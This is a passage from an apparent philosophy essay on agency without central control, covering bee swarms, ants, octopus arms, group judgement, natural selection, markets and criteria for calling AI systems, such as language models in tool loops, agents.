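If k and w are equal, the difference between the groups is the sum of all the evidence so far. If the leak is stronger, old evidence fades. If the inhibition is stronger, whichever group gets ahead early tends to win regardless of later evidence. The leak corresponds to scouts tiring of dancing, and the inhibition to stop signals.

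The two models aren't identical. For example, bees recruit one another, and a stopped bee can join the other side, whereas a neuron doesn't change sides. The decision may also take place elsewhere in the brain, because when Leor Katz and colleagues silenced the best-known group of these neurons in 2016, the monkeys chose about as well as before. The parallel in interaction patterns is still widely accepted, and *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making* describes these patterns as very similar in brain circuits and animal groups.

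This makes it difficult to cite the brain as evidence that an agent needs a central controller. The brain is the monkey's centre, but if this model is even roughly right, no neuron or group of neurons within it receives the input from both sides and makes the decision. Anyone who argues that a swarm doesn't choose because its scouts only compete would have to explain why competition between neurons is different.

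### Ants and people with the same puzzle

A swarm choosing a site makes one choice among several options, but a group moving an awkward object past obstacles has to make a series of choices and can undo its own progress. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (2024), Tabea Dreyer, Ofer Feinerman and colleagues gave ants and people the same puzzle of this kind. Both had to move a T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. Pulling the load straight towards the exit gets it stuck, because it has to turn inside the middle chamber to fit through the second slit.

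The researchers used longhorn crazy ants, which often carry large food items together, and made them treat the load as food. The puzzle came in different sizes to suit the groups. Some groups of people wore masks and sunglasses and had to work without speaking or gesturing, so that they could communicate little except by pulling.

| | Alone | Small group | Large group | Effect of working in a group |
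|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ants | 1 | About 7 | About 80 | Clear improvement with size |
| People who could talk | 1 | 6 to 9 | 26 | No significant improvement |
| People who couldn't | 1 | 6 to 9 | 26 | Worse than people working alone |

People did better than ants on average because a person can see how the puzzle works and rule out many useless moves. No ant seems to understand the puzzle. But a large group of ants tends to keep pulling in the same direction, because each ant adjusts its pull to the movement it feels through the load. This shared direction serves as a short-term memory, which makes the group less likely to repeat a mistake.

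The silent people tended to agree on the most obvious move, pulling towards the exit. Each could probably have worked out a better plan, but it would have been hard to convey by tugging. An ant has no plan of its own to give up, so it gets all the communication it needs through the load.

Ant groups do have leaders of a kind. Feinerman's group showed in 2015 that an ant that has just joined a group carrying a load, and so knows the way to the nest, can steer the load for a short time. Then its influence fades and another newcomer takes over. Eighty ants would have no central coordinator for most of the journey, yet they manoeuvre the load better than one ant can.

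### The octopus's arms

The octopus has a brain between its eyes, but about two thirds of its roughly 500 million neurons are in its arms. In 2001 Germán Sumbre and colleagues cut the connection between an arm and the brain and stimulated the nerve cord inside the arm. The arm extended much as it does when an intact octopus reaches for something, with a bend travelling towards the tip. The brain apparently doesn't have to work out each stage of the movement.

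An octopus's central brain can direct an arm when necessary. In 2011 Tamar Gutnick and colleagues gave octopuses a transparent maze with food in one compartment. The octopuses could see the food, but their arms couldn't smell or taste it from a distance. Most of them learned to send an arm into the right compartment, which the arm couldn't have found alone because it couldn't see the food.

An octopus's arms can avoid grabbing one another without the brain having to track all eight. Each arm has hundreds of suckers that grip almost anything they touch, but Nir Nesher and colleagues found in 2014 that even amputated arms, which stay active for about an hour, don't grip octopus skin. They readily grip an arm without its skin, so something in the skin seems to stop the suckers. Live octopuses sometimes did grab a severed arm by the skin, so the brain can probably override this effect.

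The octopus is less centralised than a mammal but more centralised than a jellyfish. Neuron counts are only a rough guide to centralisation. About four fifths of a person's neurons are in the cerebellum, but hardly anyone would say it is in charge. Testing which behaviours continue when the connections between the parts are cut is more informative. For example, an octopus arm disconnected from the brain can still reach, but it can't choose what the octopus reaches for.

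### Three judges

People can also form groups that make decisions together. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss how such a group can act as one. They begin with a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright, which they count as an agent because it represents how things are, has states that move it to change them, and acts accordingly. They argue that some groups meet the same conditions, but only if the group can keep its judgements logically consistent.

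Suppose three judges must decide whether someone is liable for breaking a contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke its terms.

| | Valid contract? | Terms broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each judge is consistent, but different majorities find that the first condition for liability is met, that the second is met, and that the defendant isn't liable. The court as a whole has therefore accepted three judgements that can't all be correct.

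Requiring a larger majority prevents the contradiction, but it isn't a very good solution because the court may decide nothing. If the court accepts a judgement only when more than two thirds of the judges agree, then fewer than one third reject each judgement it accepts. For the court to accept all three inconsistent judgements, at least one judge would therefore have to accept all three, which no consistent judge would do. But with three judges, "more than two thirds" means all of them, and in this case they aren't unanimous on any of the three judgements.

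In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the difficulty is general. For connected questions like these, no rule can meet four conditions at once. It would have to work whatever consistent views the members hold, always give complete and consistent results, treat members equally, and settle every proposition in the same way, using only the votes on that proposition.

Making one judge a dictator would restore consistency through a central controller. But the court can also give up the last condition. It might vote only on the contract and the terms and infer liability from the results, so the defendant loses. Or it might vote only on liability, and the defendant wins. The court could also take the questions in order and let earlier answers settle later ones. If it votes on liability first and the contract second, it must then hold that the terms weren't broken, although two of the three judges think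 they were.

None of these rules puts one judge in charge, though whoever chooses the rule may have a lot of power over the result. If the court votes on the two conditions, it will find the defendant liable even though two of its three judges disagree. We therefore can't learn the court's view by counting the judges' views on liability, and List and Pettit take this as a reason to treat the court as an agent in its own right.

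That seems right for prediction, but it is less clear that the court itself reasons, because its members are the ones who notice a contradiction and change their votes to fix it. A swarm is a clearer example in this respect, because no bee can notice that the swarm is divided.

### A controller or integration?

The ants, the swarm and the court that votes on premises all behave consistently as wholes, so they are integrated without a controller. If they are agents, agency doesn't require central coordination, and people who think it does may have integration in mind.

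Consistent behaviour doesn't by itself show integration. When it starts to rain, everyone in a square may open an umbrella at almost the same time, but they are responding to the rain and not to one another. Frankfurt's idea of guidance helps to identify integration, because we can disturb one part and see whether the others compensate in a way that serves the whole. If some ants pull a load off course, the rest may bring it back, whereas the people in the square carry on as before when one of them loses an umbrella.

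Applying this test to the whole agent also gives an answer to Frankfurt's question about pupils. A widening pupil compensates for fading light, but a person's other aims have almost no effect on it. Walking is different because thirst, a sore foot or a shout from behind can change where we go. A movement belongs to the whole agent to the extent that the rest of the agent can influence it. Buehler's executive system is one way to give the rest of the agent that influence, and he says he doesn't think of the system mainly as a particular part of the brain.

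Integration isn't sufficient for agency. A rock's parts hold together very well, but a rock is a poor candidate for an agent. An agent also doesn't need to be consistent in everything. In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga studied people whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In careful tests, each half could respond to things the other hadn't seen, and a few patients reported that one hand undid what the other had done. Most of the time, the patients still walked, talked and cooked like anyone else.

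How much integration an agent needs seems to depend on which of its actions can't happen at the same time. An octopus can explore a crevice with one arm while another brings food to its mouth, but it can't swim in two directions. A bee colony can forage in ten fields at once without loss, but it has only one queen, so it must move to a single home. It seems reasonable to require integration only where the parts would otherwise get in each other's way.

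Mann (2024), in *How an Agential Account of Biological Individuality Can Come Apart*, makes the stronger claim that the main agent is the bee colony, not the individual bee. She follows the biologist Michael Levin, who draws the boundary of a self around the parts that work towards the same goal, but she restricts these goals to survival and possibly reproduction. A worker bee puts the colony's survival above her own, much as some cells in a body die for the benefit of the rest. Some honeypot ant workers go further and spend their lives hanging from the nest ceiling as living food stores.

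Mann still counts the worker bee as an organism because she has her own metabolism. Mann admits that male bees are a difficulty, since it isn't clear that they put the colony first. A bigger difficulty is that sharing a goal isn't the same as being integrated, and doesn't guarantee integration. The people carrying the T all wanted to get it out, but that wasn't enough to integrate them. A worker bee also senses, learns and finds her own way home from a flower, so she is an intelligent agent in Okasha's sense whether or not the colony is one too. Okasha's definition doesn't rule out one agent being part of another.

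### How much communication makes one agent?

The swarm model suggests that there can be a fairly sharp threshold for inhibition. With the rates used above, two equally matched groups of scouts stay divided when σ is below about 0.06, but most scouts end up on one side when it is higher. A slight increase in how likely the bees are to head-butt each other can therefore be enough to make a divided swarm settle on one choice.

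The kind of communication matters at least as much as the amount. Indiscriminate stop signals don't break the tie, however strong they are. The judges in the example could discuss the case at length and know one another's views exactly, but the court would still contradict itself without a rule for combining their votes. The ants can solve their puzzle with far less communication, by feeling which way the load moves.

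The signals don't need to carry much knowledge either. *Hive Minded* reports that in foraging experiments, bees gave stop signals after the quality of food changed, though those bees had probably not visited the food themselves. The colony reduced its dancing in response to the change.

Groups with more capable members may need more communication, as the silent groups of people did, because each member has ideas that the others can't guess. AI agents can exchange long messages, but they can also form elaborate plans of their own. Traders in a market, by contrast, learn very little from a price about what anyone else is planning. In both cases, we would want to disturb some members and see whether the others compensate, because we can't learn that by counting messages.

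## Can natural selection or a market be an intelligent agent?

Natural selection produced the honeybee's stop signal and the octopus's suckers, which look like good engineering, yet it has no foresight, central controller or nervous system. If an intelligent agent can do without all three, there is no obvious reason to exclude natural selection.

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: members of a population differ, the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring resemble their parents. When all three hold, traits that lead to more offspring tend to become more common. None of these conditions seems much like an agent, but the process can produce an eye over enough generations.

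### Reasons that nobody had

Some ground-nesting birds pretend to have a broken wing when a predator comes near. The predator follows the bird, which flies off once it has led the predator away from the nest. Dennett spelled out the reasoning that would justify this trick. The chicks are doomed if the predator finds them, but the predator will chase an adult it thinks it can catch, such as one that seems unable to fly. The bird presumably never reasons like this, but the reasoning still explains why the behaviour exists, because birds that behaved this way lost fewer chicks.

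Dennett calls such reasons "free-floating rationales", meaning that they are reasons for a trait but no one has ever represented them. In a later version of the idea, summarized in Rouse's *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*, organisms have reasons for what they do even though they can't represent those reasons or give them to anyone. Dennett said that Mother Nature, rather than the bird, appreciated the reason, but immediately added "That is to say: nobody" (quoted in von Bülow, 2014, *Natural Selection and Dennett’s Stances*).

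Even so, Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, argues that we should explain evolution in the same terms as we explain people. He accepts that selection can only filter the variations that happen to arise, and that they don't arise because they would be useful. He replies that engineers differ from selection only in degree. A dull engineer may never think of a good design, though he will adopt it if he does. A brilliant one is more sensitive to the reasons for and against a design, but nobody is perfectly sensitive to them.

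According to the law of effect, an animal learning by trial and error repeats the actions that have had good results. Dennett (1974) describes this as closely analogous to natural selection. A rat's useful habits become more common in its behaviour, much as useful traits become more common in a population. If the rat is an agent when it learns in this way, perhaps the population is too.

Populations even seem to pass Kenton and colleagues' causal test, which is whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. In the nineteenth century, soot blackened the trees around English industrial cities, and dark peppered moths came to outnumber pale ones because birds found them harder to see. When the air became cleaner in the twentieth century, pale moths became common again. A single *E. coli* cell can't learn to ignore methylaspartate, but if swimming toward it did enough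 harm for enough generations, the population would probably evolve to stop.

### How evolution could learn

In *How Can Evolution Learn?*, Watson and Szathmáry (2016) argue that evolution can learn in the technical sense used in learning theory. A system learns in this sense if it improves through many small adjustments, each based on past results. Learning is especially useful when it generalises, meaning it also helps in situations the system hasn't met before.

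The argument depends on how genes control one another. One gene's activity can raise or lower the activity of others, and an organism's body develops from the resulting pattern. In a simple model, each gene is either on (+1) or off (−1), and b_ij is the effect of gene j on gene i. A positive b_ij tends to put gene i in the same state as gene j, and a negative b_ij tends to put it in the opposite state. Connection weights in an artificial neural network work in much the same way.

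Suppose that an organism does best in its current environment when gene i is in state s_i and gene j is in state s_j. If gene j is already in its best state, it pushes gene i by b_ij × s_j. This push helps if it has the same sign as s_i, so b_ij should have the same sign as s_i × s_j. Mutations that change b_ij in that direction tend to spread, which gives, on average,

Δb_ij ∝ s_i s_j

This has the same form as the rule the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed for the brain in 1949, under which a connection between two neurons grows stronger when they are active together. *Genetic codes optimized as a traveling salesman problem* states the genetic version as "genes that are selected together wire together".

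For example, suppose the two genes control the lengths of an animal's front and back legs. One environment favours long legs, the next favours short legs, and a third favours long front legs and short back legs. The products s_i × s_j are +1, +1 and −1, which add up to +1. A weak positive connection should therefore evolve, making the front and back legs tend to lengthen or shorten together. *Evolutionary Connectionism* describes an analysis by Pavlicev and colleagues in which a gene that controls how strongly two traits vary together evolves in this way.

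This partly answers the objection that variation arises regardless of what would be useful. Mutations are random, but their effects on the body depend on how the genes are connected, and past selection has shaped those connections. Watson, in *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?*, concludes that evolution may have started blind but has become smarter with experience. He adds that this doesn't involve any thinking ahead.

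### Eight insects

*How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea with simulated gene networks. The networks controlled the development of imaginary insects that had four features, such as front wings and antennae, each with two useful versions. The simulation selected for only three combinations from a family of eight, switching from one target to the next at regular intervals.

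The researchers then stopped selection and tested what the networks had learned. They started each network's genes at random levels of activity and recorded which insects developed. An untrained network would have produced every possible pattern equally often, and most of these patterns were useless.

| How selection worked | Insects that the evolved networks produced |
|---|---|
| New target every 2 generations | One compromise, matching none of the three targets |
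| New target every 40,000 generations | All three targets and, less often, three new members of the family |
| New target every 2 million generations | Two of the three targets |
| New target every 4 million generations | Only the first target |
| Every 20,000 generations, with random noise in the targets | The new members more often, but not the whole family |
| Every 20,000 generations, with a cost that favoured fewer connections | All eight members of the family |

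Without noise or a cost on connections, the networks at first got better at producing the whole family, but then kept improving on the three past targets while getting worse at the rest. Machine-learning researchers call this over-fitting. Noise reduced the error in reproducing the whole family only to 0.34 at best, and the error later rose again. With the cost on connections, it fell to zero. Machine-learning researchers prevent over-fitting in similar ways, by adding noise to the training examples or penalising complicated models.

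The connection cost helped because it removed connections between features that occurred together in the three targets only by chance. Those connections would have hindered new combinations. But Kouvaris and colleagues had chosen a family whose features could vary independently, where having few connections is most useful, and had tuned the strength of the cost. The result shows that selection can generalise under favourable conditions, but not how often those conditions occur in nature.

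Later models are more realistic in some respects. *Phenotypes to remember* simulated a population rather than a single lineage that accepts one improvement at a time. The evolved connections had, on average, the signs the theory predicts. *How to fit in* criticises earlier models for assumptions that suit neural networks but not genes, which can't, for instance, have a negative concentration. In its own models, cells sometimes responded well to conditions their ancestors had never met.

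None of this requires selection to favour a trait because it will be useful later. The insects with few connections did better at the time because connections reduced fitness, and their ability to produce new combinations was a side effect. Kouvaris and colleagues point out that, to generalise, a learning system likewise only has to pick up regularities in its past that also hold in its future.

It is also doubtful that everything that learns in this sense is an agent. *Evolution by natural induction* (2025) describes learning in networks whose connections give way slightly under stress and which are occasionally disturbed. Such networks can store patterns, generalise and solve difficult problems without natural selection. If a mesh of slightly stretchy springs can learn, showing that evolution learns is only weak evidence that it is an agent. The paper also suggests that selection may sometimes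 only preserve adaptations that this other process has produced, in which case selection would not fully explain them.

### What would the agent be?

People who describe evolution in terms of goals may mean the organisms that selection produces, as when a biologist says that a cactus grows spines to protect itself, or they may mean the process of selection. A process can produce things with goals without having any itself. According to Wilson, Okasha thinks that talk of goals is often justified for organisms but tends to overreach and cause confusion when applied to the process. Ayala (1970), in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, similarly holds that biologists can't do without explanations in terms of ends, but describes natural selection itself as a mechanistic process.

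It is hard even to say which object the agent would be. Natural selection happens in populations, so the obvious candidate is a population or a species. Okasha denies that a species does anything, even in the weak sense in which a heart beats. When a species "produces" a new one, the cause may be a river that changed course and split the species into two populations, which then diverged. Most adaptation also seems to be something that happens to a population rather than something the population does. If a hard winter kills the hares with the thinnest fur, the survivors' offspring will have thicker fur on average. Individual hares shiver and look for shelter, but the winter causes the change in the population.

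We could draw the boundary more widely to include the winter, which would put the cause of the change inside the agent. But a population's environment includes everything that affects its members' survival, and if all of that is inside the boundary, the agent has nothing outside it to sense or respond to. Natural selection has no boundary like the membrane that separates an *E. coli* cell, including its receptors and motors, from its surroundings.

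The peppered moths therefore pass the causal test only in a fairly weak sense. We can treat the mixture of colours in the population as its "policy", and that mixture changes when the effects of colour change. But the test doesn't show whether the population or the birds changed the mixture.

### Does selection have one goal?

Natural selection makes predators better at catching prey and prey better at escaping, so, as von Bülow points out, it is difficult to think of a goal that would make sense of both. He considers it more promising to look at one population at a time. The usual suggestion is then that its goal is to increase the fitness of the population's members, roughly the number of surviving offspring they leave.

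Selection can reduce fitness, though. Suppose some animals in a group give alarm calls, which benefit everyone but take up the caller's time or put it in danger. Let a non-caller's fitness be 10 + 3p and a caller's 9 + 3p, where p is the share of callers.

| Share of callers | Fitness of a caller | Fitness of a non-caller | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Half | 10.5 | 11.5 | 11 |
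| Nearly none | 9 | 10 | 10 |

Non-callers always do better than callers in the same group, so they spread until hardly any animals call, and the average falls from 12 to 10. Each animal's fitness depends on what the others do, so the population can move steadily towards a state that is worse for all its members. (Real animals do give alarm calls, often because the callers' relatives benefit.) Wilson reports that Okasha found no theoretical justification for the general claim that natural selection maximises fitness. Whether it does so in a given case is an empirical question.

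Sometimes a population cycles without moving towards anything. Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three types. Orange-throated males take territory from blue-throated ones, blue-throated males guard their mates against yellow-throated ones, and yellow-throated males sneak matings in the territories of orange-throated ones. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported in 1996 that each type became common in turn and then gave way to the type that beats it. No set of numbers could rank the three types from worst to best, just as none could rank the options of an animal that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

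Saying that the goal of selection is to make whatever reproduces best in the current population more common only restates what natural selection is. The statement is always true, but it adds no predictions to those that follow from Lewontin's three conditions.

Von Bülow similarly argues that attributing beliefs to Mother Nature adds nothing to an explanation. If she "wants" hares to reproduce, we might say that she favours good eyesight because she "believes" that it helps them, and that in a dark cave she would "believe" that eyes waste energy. But a belief is useful in an explanation only if it could be false, as when a man brakes too late because he wrongly believes that the road is dry. Bad luck can spread a harmful trait in a small population, but in a large one, over many generations, the traits that spread are almost always the ones that help. The facts about eyesight and reproduction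 therefore explain the result without any beliefs about them.

This is a good objection to treating selection as an intentional agent, but selection could still be an intelligent agent in Okasha's sense. A thermostat is one, and it doesn't need beliefs either. The problems with selection's boundary and goal are more serious, because a thermostat is a definite object with a definite setting.

### Ruling out goals by definition

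Some definitions of natural selection add a condition of no teleology, which means that the process must not be directed towards an end. If we accept this condition, and every intelligent agent must have a goal, then natural selection can't be an intelligent agent. But this conclusion follows from the definitions alone, so we wouldn't have learned anything about hares or moths. Lewontin's three conditions don't mention goals, so we could still ask whether the process they describe ever has any.

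The condition does draw a useful distinction between artificial and natural selection. A pigeon breeder who wants birds with larger tails lets only the birds with the largest tails breed. All three of Lewontin's conditions hold, but the breeder chooses the birds to meet a goal. Darwin called this artificial selection and used it to introduce natural selection, in which nobody chooses.

"No teleology" can also mean that variation doesn't arise because it would be useful. Experiments can test this claim about mutation. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück grew many small cultures of *E. coli* separately, then exposed each one to a virus that kills the bacteria. If the virus caused some cells to become resistant, every culture should have had a similar number of resistant cells. If resistance had arisen by chance during growth, a culture in which it arose early would contain many descendants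 of the first resistant cell, while most other cultures would have few or no resistant cells. In one set of 20 cultures, 11 had no resistant cells and one had 107, so the mutations had mostly occurred before the virus made them useful.

It seems better to treat the absence of goals as a finding about evolution on Earth than as part of the definition. If biologists found an organism that reliably produced the mutations it needed, they would learn something surprising about its cells, but natural selection could still act on the organism.

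### Crossing a valley

Watson's example of an animal's legs also shows what selection can't do. Suppose a taller animal could reach more food, but legs of unequal length would make it clumsy. Fitness in this table is relative to an animal with four short legs.

| Front legs | Back legs | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | 1.00 |
| Long | Short | 0.95 |
| Short | Long | 0.95 |
| Long | Long | 1.10 |

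Biologists call this a fitness valley, because every path from the first row to the last goes through a lower point. If each mutation affects only one pair of legs, an animal with a single mutation will leave 5 per cent fewer offspring than its neighbours. After 50 generations, its descendants' share of the population will have fallen to about 8 per cent of its starting value. An engineer who could see the whole table would accept the temporary loss to reach 1.10, but selection acts only on the difference between 1.00 and 0.95 until an animal with four long legs exists.

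A population can still cross the valley by luck. Suppose it has a million members, offspring are copies of a single parent, and each mutation occurs in one birth in 100,000. Mutation then adds clumsy animals about as fast as selection removes them when there are around 200 of each kind. These 400 animals will produce one with four long legs about every 250 generations. Only about one in six of those animals' lines will last, because even a fitter line can die out by chance while it is rare, so the population will wait about 1,400 generations on average. A population of a thousand would wait about a thousand times as long. A greater advantage from having four long legs would help such a line survive, but it wouldn't make the first animal with them appear any sooner.

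The valley disappears if front and back legs already grow together, since one mutation can then lengthen all four and raise fitness directly from 1.00 to 1.10. Past selection for matching legs could have produced this connection, so a lineage that has "learned" in this way may solve a problem that seems to require foresight. But if a later environment favours long back legs and short front ones, the same connection will hinder adaptation. A planner could notice that the problem had changed before trying anything, but a population can respond only after its members leave fewer offspring.

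Natural selection can't plan a route across a fitness valley, so it is not what Dennett calls a Popperian creature, which tests its options in an inner model before acting. This limitation doesn't rule out selection as an intelligent agent, because a rat pressing a lever from habit shares it. The case against selection as an agent has to rest on its lack of a boundary and a goal.

### Tin

Markets also solve problems without anyone in charge, but they are made up of people who plan. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) asked how a society can use its resources well when no one knows all the relevant facts. A miner knows the state of one mine, and a manufacturer knows whether a cheaper metal would work in one product. Much of this knowledge soon goes out of date, and people often couldn't put it into words for a central planner.

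Prices pass on a small but useful part of this knowledge. In the essay's best-known example, tin becomes scarcer, perhaps because a source has failed or someone has found a new use for it. The price rises, and people all over the world use less tin without knowing why it became scarcer. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* explains that this works because people's limited fields of vision overlap, so the relevant information reaches everyone through many intermediaries.

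Suppose that at a price of P, buyers want 120 − 2P tonnes of tin a week and mines supply 4P tonnes. The two amounts match at a price of 20, when 80 tonnes are sold. If half the mines close, supply falls to 2P, and the amounts match at a price of 30, when 60 tonnes are sold. Buyers now use a quarter less tin, and the largest cuts will usually have come from those with good substitutes, whom a planner would have had to identify.

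This adjustment looks goal-directed. In a 1968 lecture, published in English as Hayek (2002), he compared it to negative feedback, which is how a thermostat works. If the price is too high, unsold tin piles up and sellers cut the price. If it is too low, buyers run short and bid it up. But while a thermostat is set to a temperature its owner wants, the price of tin can settle at 30 without anyone wanting it to be 30, since buyers would like it to be lower and sellers higher.

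Hayek denied that the market has a goal. He argued that an economy in the strict sense is something like a household or a firm, in which someone uses the available means to serve a single ranking of ends. A market serves the many conflicting ends of the people in it and has no ranking of its own. If a toy maker outbids a hospital's supplier for tin, many people would call that a bad use of tin, but the market hasn't malfunctioned. Hayek accepted that markets sometimes satisfy other needs before the ones most people consider more important, and thought this was one of the main reasons people object to them.

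A firm or a court is a better candidate for an agent than a market is. When a court's judgements contradict one another, that is a fault, and its members have a reason to fix it. A market, however, can contain one trader who is sure that the price of tin will rise and another who is sure that it will fall, and their disagreement is often why they trade. Using tin well is a problem for the people who need it, and they can benefit when the market solves it even if the market has no goals of its own.

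### Optimising without an agent

We can call natural selection and markets optimising processes because they tend to produce states that rank higher by some measure, from a variety of starting points. Most intelligent agents that pursue goals are optimising processes too, but an optimising process needn't be an intelligent agent. It may have no boundary, and the measure may be one that only an observer cares about.

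Von Bülow similarly proposes that we view evolution from a "selection stance", which assumes only that a process keeps favouring some quality, not that anything chooses it. He suggests that we can view trial-and-error learning, the vertebrate immune system and perhaps even the tendency of heat to spread out in the same way. The heat example shows how little a process needs to fit this stance, which is a good reason not to call every process that fits it an "agent".

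*Intelligence or Evolution?* contrasts two explanations for an outcome: either someone wanted it, or selective forces favoured it. The essay explains market outcomes, like evolutionary ones, in the second way. It accepts that both explanations can be true at different scales. In a market they usually are, since each purchase happens because someone wanted something, but the total effect of all the purchases may be something nobody wanted.

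Treating natural selection as an agent with foresight will lead to worse predictions. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once because a bacterium with a mutation against one of them will usually still be killed by the others. Resistance to one drug is then of little use, so selection does not favour the first steps towards resisting all of them, even though a bacterium that did would flourish. Doctors create this fitness valley on purpose. The drug combination would be a less reliable defence against an enemy with foresight, who could prepare for all the drugs before meeting any of them.

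If we called natural selection an agent, we would also be more likely to confuse an organism's goals with the reasons why it evolved. Selection favoured animals that left more descendants, but the animals themselves mostly pursue food, warmth, safety and sex. People who use contraception aren't failing at their own goals just because they leave fewer descendants. Natural selection can't be persuaded with reasons as a person can, but farmers can slow the spread of insecticide-resistant insects by leaving some fields unsprayed, which makes resistance less of an advantage.

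We can distinguish natural selection from intelligent agents and still use the same mathematics for both. Kouvaris and colleagues used learning theory to predict when evolution would generalise, without assuming that evolution was an agent. Selection can also be part of how an agent works. When a virus infects someone, the immune cells whose antibodies bind it best multiply, and their descendants vary through random mutation and compete in turn. This selection takes place inside a body that it helps to keep alive, so Okasha can count the immune system as an intelligent agent without counting natural selection as one.

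## Which AI systems are agents, and by which tests?

Natural selection has produced many agents, though it may not be one itself. Machine learning also works by keeping small changes that improve the results, so the systems it produces could be agents whether or not the training process is one. Companies apply the label "AI agent" to very different products, so the label doesn't establish that a system is an agent.

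### Three systems

An older chess program, such as Deep Blue, works through its possible moves, the replies to them, and the replies to those. It scores the resulting positions by rules its programmers wrote, then plays the move that leads to the best position it can force. This is foresight, because the program chooses a move for what it predicts will follow. But the program deals only with chess positions, and it doesn't learn from losing.

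A language model has a much wider range. Given some text, it calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. When the model answers a single prompt, it gets no feedback on what the answer led to, and the exchange doesn't change the model. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, compare the model to the man in the film *Memento* who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

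The third system is the same model in a loop. Suppose someone asks it to fix a bug in a large program. It writes a command, another program runs the command, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. It may search the code, make a change, run the tests, and try something else if any fail, for hours if necessary. A file records what it has already tried. The model itself is the same as before, but its outputs can now change the program, and it can respond to those changes.

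Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, point out that a language agent stores its goals in ordinary language, where people can read them. People can also edit them, so changing "fix the fault" to "describe the fault" gives the same model a different job.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the model as a function that turns prompts into answers, and describes using it either to choose the agent's actions or to simulate the environment and produce the results of those actions. For example, one copy could play an explorer while another described the cave. We would call only the explorer an agent, although the two copies are identical, so the difference must come from how the software connects them.

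A loop doesn't guarantee a good agent. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language-model agents aren't "normal agents", because they inherit the faults of the models inside them. The models keep no state between calls, their choices are partly random, and a small change of wording can change what they do. These faults are good reasons not to trust such a system with a bank account, but weaker reasons to deny that it is an agent, since people also lose track of their goals and respond to wording. Researchers also have to measure again how serious the faults are in each generation of models.

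### Learning from results

Butlin judges whether a system is an agent by how it learned, and concludes that reinforcement learning produces agents and supervised learning doesn't. In supervised learning, trainers show the system an example and adjust it towards the correct output, and its answer doesn't affect which example comes next. In reinforcement learning, the system's outputs affect what it meets next, and the reward may come many steps later. The system can therefore learn to do something that brings no reward in itself but makes a later reward possible, as a chess player gives up a piece to win the game.

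Language models usually go through both kinds of training. They first learn to predict text. If the training text is "Elephants don't play chess" and the model predicts "cards", the trainers adjust it towards "chess", but the model still continues from "chess", so its prediction doesn't affect the text it sees next. Later, trainers often reward whole answers, or whole attempts at a task with tools. The model then has to continue from its own earlier words and actions, so an early step can earn a reward through what it makes possible. By Butlin's criterion, a model with only the first kind of training isn't an agent, even when it runs in a loop, but there is a good case that a model with the second kind is.

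In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model learns only from these examples, even if the larger one learned by reinforcement. In that case, the criterion would count only the larger model as an agent, which would be strange if the two behaved in exactly the same way.

A system trained to imitate an agent can predict the agent's next action fairly well and still be unable to do the agent's job. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes a test in which models run a business for 90 days. The researchers trained an open model on 65,235 actions from 44 highly profitable runs by leading models, and its prediction error on records it hadn't seen fell from 0.499 to 0.273. But when it took over the business at day 60, from 24 different starting points, it stopped early in 17 cases and never beat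 the original run. Many of the failures were badly formed commands or overlong outputs, so they don't show that the model lacked foresight.

Reinforcement learning doesn't require foresight, because a system can learn which actions tend to be rewarded without predicting their results. Butlin (2023) argues that only systems that search forward through a model of their environment have the stronger status of acting for reasons. These systems represent the facts that count in favour of an action, given their goals, and act on those facts.

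### Five dimensions

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, doubts that any single criterion is enough. He gives each system a profile with five dimensions.

- Goal-directedness is a tendency to seek or maintain certain states in many different situations.
- Autonomy is the ability to start and continue without outside intervention, and at higher levels to rely more on learning than on built-in knowledge.
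- Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help.
- Planning is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over time.
- Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons.

Only goal-directedness is necessary for agency. A robot that chose all its movements at random could start by itself and knock things over, but it wouldn't be an agent. A pocket calculator isn't one either, because it doesn't keep seeking out any particular state. A chess program passes this test, since supposing that it wants to capture the queen helps us predict its moves.

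Dung thinks that a language model on its own lacks autonomy and efficacy. It does nothing until a prompt arrives, and it only produces text for a person to act on. But something can lack efficacy and still be an agent. People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, have very little efficacy but score highly on everything else. Influence also depends on circumstances. *Agency from a causal perspective* observes that a model with millions of users has far more influence than the same model with only its developers to talk to.

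The loop raises efficacy most obviously, because the system can run code or send a message itself. It raises autonomy less, because somebody still has to give the first instruction, though the software then keeps calling the model without further prompting. Planning is harder to assess. Dung counts sensitivity to means and ends only if the system learned it, so the old chess program's ten-move lookahead doesn't count. That seems too strict, because the programmers built in the ability to look ahead but didn't work out the plan the program follows in a particular game.

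Intentionality is the most demanding dimension. Dung requires beliefs that a system can combine freely and revise in the light of evidence, and probably also an ability to consider its reasons *as* reasons and reject bad ones. A model in a loop can write "this test fails because the file is missing, so I should restore the file", then find that the file exists and retract the claim. This text alone doesn't show whether the model considered a reason or only produced the kind of text people write when they do. That depends on what happens inside the model.

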